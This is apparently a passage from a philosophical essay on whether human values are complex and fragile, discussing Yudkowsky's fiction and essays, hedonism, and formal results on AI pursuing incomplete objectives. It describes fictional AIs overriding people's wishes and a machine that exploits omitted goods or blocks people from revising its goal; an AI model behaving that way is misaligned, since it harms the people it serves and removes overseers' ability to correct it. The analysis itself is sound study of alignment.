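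In "Sacrificial Fire", which became the true ending, the Confessor stuns Akon because Akon would keep his word. The Confessor takes the ship back to Huygens and gives the order to destroy its sun. To warn the planet, the crew uses the local prediction market to bet nearly everything it owns that the route to Earth will close in three hours and 41 minutes and that everyone left behind will die.

The president of the market's clearing house says this isn't long enough to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children, but that she could get everybody out in eight hours. She demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship, but her own Confessor stuns her too. Some ships escape, many of them full of children. The ship's engineer puts the death toll at fifteen billion, although it must be slightly lower because of those who escaped.

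The president has a serious argument, because nobody on the ship knows how close behind the Super Happies are. Her own Confessor replies that any delay puts the whole human future at risk. The first ending partly supports the Confessor's view, because in it a Super Happy ambassador arrives almost immediately after the humans.

But the true ending repeats much of what is wrong with the offer, because the Confessor also acts without asking the people affected. The Super Happies would remake humanity for the sake of humanity and its children, and the Confessor kills most of a planet for the sake of the rest of humanity, some of whom might have preferred to live without pain. In the last few minutes before the blast reaches the ship, the engineer is in agony over what he has done to his home planet. When someone suggests stunning him so that he never wakes up, he refuses, because "if hurting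 is that much of a crime, then the Superhappies are right."

### Telling value rewriting from moral progress

In the first ending, the survivors will eventually be glad that the Super Happies came and regret that they didn't eat the bodies of the dead infants. Their gladness isn't evidence that the change was good, because the Super Happies chose what they would be glad about. But people also approve of real moral progress in hindsight. Hardly anyone today wants slavery back, and critics of abolition could have predicted that. Later approval therefore doesn't show whether a change was moral progress or a rewriting of people's values.

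Requiring everyone's approval in advance would be too strict. The human pilot quotes Thomas Clarkson, who began campaigning against the slave trade in 1785, when the people who profited from it would have voted to keep it.

In a much more disturbing example from the novella, the Confessor, who is more than 500 years old, tells Akon that his generation nearly overthrew the government when younger people legalized rape. Akon finds this quaint and can't imagine what the harm would be. One reader explained the passage as an example of a human value that has already changed, and said the change should repel readers for the same reason the Super Happies' plan does. Humans made this change without aliens editing their brains, so even a change that comes from within a society and has wide support can be terrible.

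A more useful test is whether the method that produced a change would have worked just as well for the opposite change. The Babyeaters' poem persuades nobody on the human ship, because the crew can examine its arguments and see that they don't connect eating children to anything humans care about. The Super Happies' technology would make humans accept it anyway, but it would work equally well to make them crave gravel. Clarkson had to convince people who already cared about suffering by telling them facts they hadn't known or had ignored, and those facts could not have made them love the slave trade.

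This test needs some adjustment. A depressed woman who takes medication changes her brain directly rather than through reasons, but she takes it because she already wants to enjoy her life again, so her present values support the change. Propaganda has the opposite problem, because it uses words but can serve almost any cause. Some of what parents and schools do to children would also fail the test. And people can argue each other into cruelty, so even when the test shows that they came to a new value through their own judgement, they still have to judge whether it is a good one.

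The Super Happies could have started with volunteers and let unaltered people watch what happened, with the power to stop it. The observers would have to be unaltered because the volunteers' contentment would prove very little. Someone who could no longer feel embarrassment might also stop noticing when she had hurt a friend, though her friends would still see it.

People would probably accept some parts of the offer by their present values and reject others. Many would accept an end to bodily pain, since they already ask for anaesthetics, and Akon had doubts about the child's broken finger before anyone had altered his brain. Romantic trouble is a harder case, because someone may want their heartbreak to end without wanting to become incapable of heartbreak. People would completely reject eating infants, because no human value leads to it. But the Super Happies offer all of these changes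 as a single package, so anyone who wanted an end to pain would also have to accept the desire to eat infants.

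## Why human values may not reduce to one good

People who would accept the Super Happies' pain relief but refuse the rest of the package are treating freedom from pain as one good among several. Yudkowsky defended this view of human values in three essays from November 2007, more than a year before he wrote the novella. Some philosophers instead think that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, and on their view the Super Happies may be mostly right.

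### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump. It is mindless and works through a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If a user specifies heads and then flips a coin, the coin will land heads.

The user can also give each outcome its own reset probability. If outcome *i* normally has probability pᵢ and its reset probability is rᵢ, its final probability is proportional to pᵢ × (1 − rᵢ). If the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100. To get as much of something as possible, the user makes resets less likely as the amount rises.

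In Yudkowsky's example, a fire has trapped the user's elderly mother in a building, and he can't reach her because he is in a wheelchair. The pump doesn't understand English, so he holds her photograph up to its scanners to identify her, then sets it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump has a Regret Button, and pressing it automatically counts as a terrible outcome in every wish, but a burning beam falls and crushes the user before he can reach it.

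An explosion is much less likely than an ordinary rescue, so the pump is likely to produce one only if it strongly favours distance. Suppose firefighters would carry the mother 20 metres away on one such evening in ten, and an explosion would throw her 100 metres on one in a million. The rescue starts out 100,000 times as likely. If every extra ten metres doubles an outcome's chance of escaping a reset, the explosion gains a factor of only 256, and the rescue remains far more likely. If every extra ten metres multiplies that chance by ten, the explosion gains a factor of 100 million and becomes 1,000 times as likely as the rescue.

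The user could try to repair the wish by adding that the building must not fly apart. His mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky lists other things the son cares about that a slightly better wish could still leave out.

| What the wish mentions | What the pump could still do |
|---|---|
| Her distance from the building | Blow her out of it |
| Her distance, and an intact building | Drop her from a window |
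| Her getting out alive | Leave her horribly burned |
| Her life and health | Have a giant purple monster seize her and carry her out |
| Her life, health and peace of mind | Send her through a wormhole to a desert island, away from everyone she knows |

The wish would also have to specify which losses are acceptable in rescuing her. The family dog might be killed by a car while running for help, which most people would accept but would rather avoid. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be acceptable to save her if a convicted murderer died instead, or two murderers, or if every copy of Bach's "Little Fugue in G minor" vanished. He also asks whether the answer changes if she has a terminal illness and only eighteen months to live.

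People overlook these gaps because they never consider plans they would find appalling. Yudkowsky gives the example of biologists who expected natural selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism instead, especially of immature females.

Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie that shared all the wisher's values would be safe, but then the wisher wouldn't need to make a wish.

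The example is convincing about proxies, but the son never valued distance for its own sake, so the failure of a wish about distance doesn't show how many things he does value. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, could replace the whole table with one instruction to bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. That would usually rule out the explosion, the fall, the burns, the terror and the desert island, because they all cause suffering or cut short a life the mother would have enjoyed.

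The hedonist's instruction also settles the questions about trade-offs, but many people would reject the results. Under it, a murderer's pleasure counts the same as anyone else's. If the pump could save only one person, it would let the mother burn to save a slightly more cheerful neighbour, unless the son's grief outweighed the difference. The son wants the pump to save his mother in particular, even if the neighbour has more pleasure ahead.

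### What "no short description" means

Yudkowsky uses an idea from computer science when he claims that values have no short description. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can produce a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly needs a program about a million bits long, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in 1,000 such records can be shortened by more than ten bits.

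Yudkowsky accepts that a finite program could reproduce a table of how a person would judge every possible outcome, because a brain is finite, but he points out that a finite program need not be small. In a note he added in May 2024, he explains that the essay is about how much information an AI's goal would have to contain, not what an AI could understand or predict.

However, a short rule can generate a very long list. Yudkowsky compares the patched wish to a program that someone teaches arithmetic one fact at a time, such as that fifteen plus fifteen is thirty but fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one. That list never ends, but the rule for addition fits in a few lines. So the comparison shows that patching is hopeless for someone who doesn't know the rule, but not that the rule for human values is long, and hedonists think they already know that rule.

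The hedonist's rule, "maximize pleasure," is short because English speakers already know roughly what pleasure is. A program would have to specify which physical states count as pleasure and how much each one counts. The philosopher Fred Feldman argues in *Utilitarianism, Hedonism, and Desert* (1997) that no single feeling is present in all pleasures. If he is right, even one good might need a long description. Conversely, someone could value five unrelated things that were all easy to specify. Complexity of value therefore combines the claim that people value many things with the claim that those things have no short description. Evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

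### How evolution produced many desires

*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) is Yudkowsky's account of how people came to want so many things. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists measure this as inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts the copies an organism helps its relatives pass on. Hardly anyone cares about fitness in this sense, and people happily use contraception. Yudkowsky asks why a process that selected for only one thing didn't produce creatures who wanted only that.

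Yudkowsky thinks a creature whose only goal was to reproduce is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew it needed food to reproduce, and it would stop eating sweets if they harmed its chances. But evolution can't redesign a whole brain at once, and early brains couldn't work out that a child who eats fat now is more likely to survive the winter. Evolution made fatty food taste good instead, and it produced other rewards for building nests, helping siblings and forming alliances. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. Yudkowsky writes that the original goal had "splintered into a thousand shards of desire".

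This explains why people have many desires, but a complicated cause doesn't have to produce a complicated result. A pebble that knocks against other stones for thousands of years may end up so nearly round that its radius describes its shape. Evolution went the other way, producing complicated creatures from a simple criterion. The history shows how human values could have become complicated, but people still have to examine the values themselves to find out whether they are.

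A hedonist could also accept every step of Yudkowsky's account. Perhaps animals evolved to have one reward, pleasure, with many triggers. People would then value both apples and Bach only for the pleasure they bring. To answer the hedonist, Yudkowsky needs an example of something people value apart from any pleasure it brings. Some desires may also not reflect values, as when a smoker craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away.

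### A pill for the joy of discovery

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recounts a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had argued in a talk that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that they would be much more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky said he would then make sure never to take them, which surprised Stock.

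Yudkowsky accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but he denies that this makes happiness their only reason for acting. If he takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post, he wants to get rid of his headache, but he may also want to finish the post. Someone who reduces all value to happiness has to show that nothing else counts in any decision, not just that happiness always counts most.

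His own view is closer to hedonism than the anecdote suggests. He says he would not value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. Everything he can think of that he values involves people's experiences at some point. But he wants those experiences to be of something real, so a scientific discovery has its full value only if someone really discovers something and enjoys it.

One commenter replied that if Yudkowsky values something other people don't, valuing it must make him happy. This makes hedonism true by definition, and the same reasoning would apply to a parent who knowingly gave up her own happiness for her child. Another commenter doubted that the pill would work, because the mind would look for the accomplishment and find nothing. A stronger pill could also supply a false memory, but Yudkowsky says he would refuse to enter a simulated world even if he could forget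 having done so.

The forum post *This may be a minor nit, but… is this forum collectively anti-orgasmium* raises a sharper objection by comparing Yudkowsky's reasoning to that of a dying patient who refuses antibiotics because she wants to keep her body natural. She may sincerely value naturalness for its own sake and still be making a terrible mistake, which is a good reason not to treat every sincere preference as proof of a value. But the patient loses her life and everything she would have done with it, whereas Yudkowsky loses only some pleasure. We can't tell whether he is also making a mistake without first knowing whether anything besides pleasure matters.

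### The case for hedonism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Well-Being*, a full hedonist holds that pleasure is good because it is pleasant, not because it fulfils human nature or serves some other end. Much of the view's appeal comes from how hard it is to see how something could be good for a person who never enjoys it in any way.

The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp defends hedonism in a workshop paper, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003). His hedonism concerns what makes a life good for the person living it, and he allows that people are often motivated by things other than pleasure. He can therefore accept that Yudkowsky doesn't want the pill and still think Yudkowsky would be better off taking it.

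Crisp considers an objection he devised. A soul waiting in heaven can choose to live as the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at 77 after a successful and cheerful life, or as an oyster with only mild pleasures, like those of floating very drunk in a warm bath. The oyster can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains one, the oyster's total overtakes his after 77,000 years. Many people would still choose to be Haydn.

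Crisp replies that duration and intensity don't settle how enjoyable something is. Someone who has just read *Pride and Prejudice* may say that she could never enjoy lemonade as much, however long the drink lasted, because she enjoyed the novel's wit, syntax and characters. In his view, these qualities make the book more enjoyable, but only her enjoyment makes her life better.

This reply has two problems. If no amount of lemonade could make up for missing the novel, she should never cross a road to buy a glass, because a car might kill her before she finishes the book. Prime Intellect's strict ranking had the same fault. The reply also makes the hedonist's rule longer, because the amount of pleasure now depends on things like wit and syntax.

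Crisp then imagines the angel offering to alter the soul's desires so that it wants the oyster's pleasures very strongly. He thinks a hedonist must accept that the oyster's life would then be better for the soul. A hedonist who accepts this can't object to rewriting values as such, since the Super Happies' changes would also be good for people if the changes led to more enjoyment.

Crisp's second target is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which stimulates the brain of someone floating in a tank so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Researchers have since surveyed people about whether they would plug in, but Crisp instead compares three lives. A novelist writes a great book, makes scientific discoveries, is kind and brave, and enjoys it all. A second woman, on the machine from birth, has exactly the same experiences but does none of these things.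 A third woman achieves everything the novelist does but enjoys none of it.

According to hedonism, the novelist and the woman on the machine are equally well off. Crisp admits most people will recoil from this. He suggests they value achievement partly because people who pursue it for its own sake tend to enjoy their lives more than people who pursue pleasure directly. Hunter-gatherers probably also rewarded achievement with food and status. He points out that writing *War and Peace* is trivial from a god's perspective, compared with creating the universe, but nobody has to adopt that perspective to decide whether an experience is enjoyable.

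Crisp's best example is the woman without pleasure. It is hard to believe that her life is good for her, however much she achieves. This counts strongly against the view that achievement is enough by itself, but it leaves open whether achievement adds something when a person also enjoys it. Crisp asks why, if appreciating beauty can add to well-being alongside enjoyment, it can't do so alone. But some things have value only in combination. A left shoe is nearly useless without the right one, but that doesn't mean only the right shoe matters. Yudkowsky's view that a discovery must be both real and enjoyed fits all three lives better than hedonism does.

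Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend hedonism as part of utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's well-being. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), they follow the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in holding that only conscious experiences have value in themselves. They therefore think that someone who prefers strawberry sorbet but chooses toffee has done something slightly wrong if nobody else gains from it. They admit that many people will find this absurd.

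Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply to such reactions mainly by arguing that people should distrust most of their moral intuitions. Evolution would have made people favour their own families whether or not relatives matter more. It would not have made them care equally about distant strangers, because making sacrifices for strangers seldom spreads one's genes. The two philosophers therefore think equal concern for everyone is more likely to be something people grasp by reason. They call this argument persuasive but not decisive.

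Evolutionary explanations could discredit a reader's admiration for struggle, loyalty and achievement in the same way. But evolution also explains why pain seems bad, because animals that didn't mind injuries left fewer descendants. A hedonist can answer that people feel how bad pain is while they are having it, rather than merely believing it is bad, as they might believe honour is good. This is a good answer for pain, but it gives less support to the claim that nothing else is bad, because feeling that pain is bad doesn't show whether betrayal is bad too.

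Singer and de Lazari-Radek also concede that they have trouble saying what pleasure is. If it is one particular feeling, they need to explain why that feeling should be the only good, even for someone who doesn't want it. If it is whatever feeling people desire for its own sake, a critic can ask why other things people desire for their own sake don't count. Crisp's 2003 paper defined enjoyment in terms of desire and replied that only experiences count. His 2006 version defended the older view that enjoyment has its own distinctive feeling.

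Even hedonists may have to weigh two different things, pleasure and pain. Singer and de Lazari-Radek had claimed that utilitarianism gives definite answers in principle, unlike the theory of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought people have several basic duties and must use judgement when these conflict. In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* (2016), Crisp replied that Ross's view has not been ruled out, and pointed out that hedonists must balance pleasure against pain. Sidgwick had treated pain as negative pleasure, but the philosopher Adam Shriver argues that the brain handles the two very differently. Singer and de Lazari-Radek say Shriver's work leaves them unsure whether they have an adequate answer.

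### Pearce's programme

David Pearce's plan to abolish suffering, which Yudkowsky weighs in *Serious Stories*, covers all sentient life, including wild animals. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, published online in 1995, Pearce proposes using biotechnology to raise the whole range of people's moods, so that they could still tell from their feelings when something had gone wrong. A woman whose mood now varies between −5 and +5 might vary between +5 and +15. A quarrel with a friend could lower her mood from +12 to +7, so she would still have a reason to make up.

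Some people are already unusually cheerful, and they still have friends, work and opinions. If everyone could be at least as happy as they are, people might get rid of misery and keep nearly everything else they value. This proposal is much better than wireheading and challenges Yudkowsky's position, because the objections to constant stimulation or to a pill that produces the feeling of discovery would not apply.

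The difficulty arises when people think a feeling ought to be painful. When the woman's friend dies, her mood might drop from 12 to 6, which would still be better than her best day now. She might still organize the funeral and miss him in every practical way. Someone who values grief would say she has lost part of what it means to love him. Pearce could reply that people praise grief mainly because they have never had a choice about it.

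A strict hedonist would want the mood swings only because they are useful. If machines could notice and repair every problem, it would be better to keep the woman at +15 forever, and she would end up like the wireheads in Williams's novel. Pearce can avoid this conclusion because he puts ending suffering ahead of maximizing pleasure, but then pleasure is no longer the only consideration.

### Do the stories argue against hedonism or assume it is false?

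A story can test hedonism only if the people in it are really happy. Caroline is not, so a hedonist can agree with her that life in Cyberspace has gone wrong. The separation in "Failed Utopia #4-2" is not much of a test either, because readers see Stephen only in the first minutes of shock. They have to trust the AI's forecast that he will be happier, and their horror at the story may be partly sympathy for his pain. A hedonist who believed the forecast would have to prefer this world to the old one, though she could still fault the AI for not finding a way to avoid the grief.

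The wireheads come closer, since nobody suggests that they are suffering. But Williams describes them only from the outside, and Caroline assumes that continuous pleasure isn't a human life when she argues that they have in effect died. Readers who already reject hedonism will find this obvious, but a hedonist will think the wireheads are the best-off people in the novel.

"Three Worlds Collide" contains more of an argument, because Yudkowsky gives the Lady 3rd a serious case and Akon fails to answer part of it. A hedonist would agree with her about pain, embarrassment and heartbreak. The hedonist would also have no objection in principle to eating infants that never become conscious, though she might see no point in it. She would read the last line of the first ending, in which Akon lives happily ever after, as a plain statement that things turned out well for him.

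A hedonist could still criticize the Super Happies, because many people kill themselves and their children before the change, and a slower approach might have saved them. Crisp's hedonism also leaves room for moral values separate from well-being, so he could say that the aliens make people better off but still wrong them by using force. The other ending would look far worse to a hedonist, because the Confessor kills nearly fifteen billion people to save the rest from a life without pain.

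Yudkowsky's stories mostly illustrate a conclusion he argues for in his essays. A reader's revulsion is some evidence that people value more than pleasure, but hedonists can explain it by saying that she judges the new life by her current desires and sees mainly the moment of loss. They find it harder to explain why people still prefer the novelist's life to the same experiences on a machine, when neither life contains loss or shock.

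Pluralists, who believe that many things are good in themselves, have to explain which of the things people want belong on the list. The Babyeaters sincerely value the winnowing for its own sake. The Confessor answers that when humans ask what is right, they are asking what humans care about. That deals with aliens but not with disagreements among humans. A father may value his family's honour for its own sake and be willing to kill his daughter for it. A hedonist can reject that value immediately because of the suffering and the lost life. A pluralist can point to the daughter's life and freedom, but still needs a reason to count achievement, but not honour, as good in itself.

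## How much is lost when one value is left out

Suppose pluralists are right that people value many things for their own sake. Yudkowsky argued in "Value is Fragile" (January 2009) that if a machine pursued all of those things except one, the future could lose nearly all its worth, even though it seems natural to expect most of it to remain.

### A future that lacks only boredom

His main example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, meaning the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants all the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels as though it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. He also imagines a mind that makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so no one is there to enjoy them, although he isn't sure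 such a mind is possible. A summary of the essay in *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile* describes the resulting futures as "dull, flat, pointless, or empty".

Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would do this much damage, but not that every omission would. In his earlier essay *In Praise of Boredom*, he wrote that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

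A mind must try new things to learn, but Yudkowsky argues that it can want novelty purely as a means, without ever getting bored. Imagine a diner who will eat out a million times in a town with 100 restaurants. If she only wants the best meals, she might spend 1,000 evenings trying each restaurant ten times, then eat at the best one on the other 999,000. Most people would want a change long before that, even if they were sure they had found the best restaurant. Yudkowsky thinks this desire for variety is a quirk of how evolution built human minds, so other minds needn't share it.

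One reader replied that animals with large brains, long lives and changing surroundings, such as parrots and dogs, suffer from boredom. The reader argued that minds that have to compete would still need to learn, so they would presumably keep the capacity for boredom. Yudkowsky thought evolved aliens had a medium chance of having something like human boredom, and that an AI that had improved itself from a jumble of code had a low chance. The reader's argument would not help the people in Prime Intellect's care or in Stephen's world, because the machine faces no competition.

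The value lost in the repetitive future depends on how much each repetition is worth. Suppose the best experience is worth 100 points and the mind has it a million times. If every repetition counts in full, the total is 100 million, and a hedonist would say that nothing has gone wrong. If repetitions add nothing, the total is 100. Bostrom's remark about the 162,330th cup of tea suggests that some pleasures are closer to the first case. The example therefore convinces only someone who already thinks that variety determines how much other goods are worth, rather than being one more good alongside them.

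### The same two goods, added or multiplied

Complexity alone doesn't make value fragile, as a small calculation shows. An AI has ten units of resources to divide between happiness, *h*, and human ties, *t*, so *h* + *t* = 10. Its goal includes only happiness, so it chooses *h* = 10 and *t* = 0. People value both, but they could do so in more than one way.

| What people truly value | Best division | Value of the best division | Value of the AI's division | Share kept |
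|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*h* + √*t* | 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 71% |
| *h* × *t* | 5 and 5 | 25 | 0 | 0% |

If the values of happiness and human ties add, each is worth having by itself, though each increase helps less than the last. Losing all human ties is then a serious loss, but people still have a lot of happiness. If the values multiply, happiness is worth something only to people who have ties, so a world of blissful people without ties is worth nothing. Both formulas contain the same goods, are about equally complex, and even recommend the same division between happiness and ties.

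Suppose people value *n* goods, and true value is the sum of the square roots of the resources spent on each. An AI that leaves out one good and divides its resources equally among the rest achieves √((*n* − 1)/*n*) of the maximum possible value. This share rises with *n*, so leaving out one good loses a smaller fraction of the value when people value more goods.

| Number of goods people value | Share kept if the goods add | Share kept if they multiply |
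|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 0% |
| 5 | 89% | 0% |
| 10 | 95% | 0% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 0% |

If goods add in this way, greater complexity makes a single omission *less* harmful, because each good is a smaller part of the whole. Listing 100 things that people value therefore gives no reason to think that losing one would be a disaster.

Even when values multiply, leaving one out doesn't always lose everything. If true value is *h* × (5 + *t*), ties make happiness better, but a hermit's happiness still counts. The best division is then 7.5 units of happiness and 2.5 of ties, which is worth 56.25. The AI's division, with all 10 units in happiness, is worth 50, or 89% of that. The loss is total only if the other goods are worthless without the missing one, which is plausible for consciousness, since nobody can enjoy anything without it, but much less plausible for a sense of humour.

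### When an omitted good can fall without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved an early formal result about omitted goods that doesn't require the goods to be multiplied together. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force her to trade them off. She gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to better meet that goal.

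They first show that if the robot's work settles down to a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal. This makes precise Russell's warning that a system will often push the variables missing from its objective to extremes.

A low level of some attribute might be tolerable, so the main theorem needs more assumptions. For any given level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact set, which roughly means that moving the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. The robot will then eventually bring the person down to any given level of utility, however terrible, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. This happens whichever attributes she put in the goal and however the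 robot pursues it. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the compactness condition fails, a robot can pursue some incomplete goals as far as possible without leaving her permanently below a certain level.

To see why the lowest level matters, suppose there are still ten units, but ties can fall below zero, with negative numbers meaning that people have become enemies. True value is (1 − 2^−*h*) + (1 − 2^−*t*), which meets the compactness condition.

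| Happiness, *h* | Human ties, *t* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 11 | −1 | 0.00 |
| 15 | −5 | −30 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,022 |

Each step down the table increases happiness, so the AI keeps going if it can. By the end, the extra happiness is worth almost nothing and the enmity is terrible, even though the formula only adds the two goods together. If ties couldn't fall below zero, the AI would stop at *h* = 10 and keep just over half of the best possible value.

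How alarming the theorem is therefore depends on its assumption about how far an omitted good can fall while the machine still gains by reducing it. An AI that wants people's time for something else can stop them from seeing their friends, but then it has already taken all the time they spent together. Making them hate each other would free no more time and would probably reduce their happiness. Other goods have no such limit. If a factory's only goal is output, it may gain a little from each additional tonne of poison it puts into a river.

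Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example has a milder outcome. A website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention means that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best the designers can do is 5 of each, for a total of 20. But well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so they tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, eventually below its starting point.

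If the system's objective is simply revenue plus engagement, it ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other goods. The total is 14.1, again 71% of the best. The percentage is the same because this example is the sum of square roots in another form, with half of the goods left out. The designers would have done better to leave the site alone, but not all of the value is lost.

The paper also offers two remedies. One is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it found it. If its goal also values the mentioned attributes as the person does, any gain the robot makes toward that goal benefits the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of things. For example, Stephen's AI would have had to leave him with Helen without anyone telling it that marriages matter.

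Their other remedy is for people to revise the robot's goal at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most at that moment. If people start with 2 units of happiness and 8 of ties, for example, they can safely ask for more happiness until they reach 5 and 5, and then they have to stop the robot or change its goal. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and never interferes with their ability to revise its goal. Lawrence loses that ability on the first day, and Stephen's programmer has only a few hours to use it.

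### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A goal can also go badly wrong without omitting anything. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the machine's goal includes everything worth having but also slightly rewards something that is useful only as a means.

In the paper's main example, an agent receives a large reward each time it reaches its real aim, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the aim is worth 100 points and the agent can reach it once every 1,000 days, which averages 0.1 points a day. If the designer also gives 5 points for each day the agent holds the means to that aim, the agent can earn 50 times as much by holding the means forever, so it never pursues the aim. Similarly, a man who saves for a trip may never take it if he comes to enjoy looking at his bank balance.

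The extra reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the real aim, yet the designer gets nothing she wanted, because the agent can collect the small reward every day and the large one only rarely. Prime Intellect has a similar fault. People usually want safety so that they can get on with their lives, but Lawrence's First Law treats safety as an end in itself, and the machine can act on that law at every moment.

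*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates research on badly specified goals to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for a worker whose actions she can't fully observe. If she pays him for what she can measure, he may neglect the rest of his work. But his neglect usually has limits, because he cares about things besides his pay and can only do so much in a day.

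### A future's value as a product

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill reach a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's without relying on a machine with a faulty goal. They ask how likely humanity is to achieve most of what it could if it survives but nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach, and they give extinction a value of zero.

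Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by imagining gambles. If a future is worth less than half as much as the best one, a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than getting that future for certain. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and at peace. Many people would refuse to risk extinction on a coin toss for something better, which by this measure means they consider the utopia at least half as good as the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this intuition is appealing, but they conclude that it is probably wrong.

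One of their reasons is that a future could contain a serious flaw that its inhabitants don't notice. They might mistreat digital minds, for instance, or engineer their own preferences until they are content with a mediocre life. The example closest to the stories is a future full of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. If only pleasure matters, this future could be close to the best possible use of resources, and a civilization of friendship and achievement would be a great waste. But if friendship and achievement matter too, a future of happiness machines would lack almost all the value it could have had.

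Their model treats the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each a random number between 0 and 1. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series the essay belongs to, includes an example with six factors: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but the single low number brings their product down to 0.021.

With *N* independent factors, the average value of a future is 1 divided by 2 to the power *N*. With five factors, the average is about 0.03, and even a future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034. The best feasible future, taken here as one better than 99.9% of the others, has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that.

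The assumption that the factors are independent matters a lot. A society wise enough to get one of them right might well get the others right too. If all five rose and fell together, about 13% of futures would reach half the value of the best one, more than eight times as many as if they were independent.

The result also depends on how finely someone divides the factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that if there are hundreds of them, the average future could be worth 10 to the power −20 of a near-best one, which would make improving the future astronomically more important than surviving. In the model above, about 66 factors are enough to produce that figure. But no fact determines whether "human ties" is one factor or whether friendship, family and romantic love are three. Counting three factors instead of one means multiplying the average value by an eighth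 rather than a half. Multiplying the factors shows how one flaw could spoil a future, but the resulting numbers aren't evidence that one would.

A future with only a small fraction of the best possible value can still be very good. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren or hollow, since today's world without its harm and pain might be worth no more. Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity could easily miss most of what is possible and still live in a world that is wonderful by present standards, whereas Yudkowsky fears a future with almost nothing of value in it.

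### Which ethical views escape

In addition to their argument from the product, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider different ways of valuing futures and ask which are "fussy", meaning that very few futures count as mostly great, and which are "easygoing".

On some views, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, with no upper limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible. To achieve most of that, a society would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way, because the best uses are probably far better than nearly all the others.

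Other views put a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity can add so little to the total that the value it adds still grows practically in proportion to resources. The ceiling matters only if it applies to humanity's own contribution and is low enough that humanity could reach it.

Even then, it matters how good and bad things combine. Suppose both are measured in units of one common-sense utopia, and *x* units score *x*/(*x* + 1), which approaches 1 as *x* grows. A vast civilization might contain a million units of good and two of bad. Scoring the good and the bad separately gives almost 1 for the good minus two-thirds for the bad, leaving about a third. Subtracting the two units of bad first and then scoring what remains gives almost 1.

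| How the view measures value | What a mostly great future requires | Fussy? |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | Nearly all reachable resources in nearly their best use | Yes |
| A ceiling on the value of the universe | In practice, the same | Yes |
| A low ceiling on humanity's contribution, with good and bad scored separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere | Yes |
| A low ceiling on humanity's contribution, with bad subtracted from good first | Enough good left over | No |

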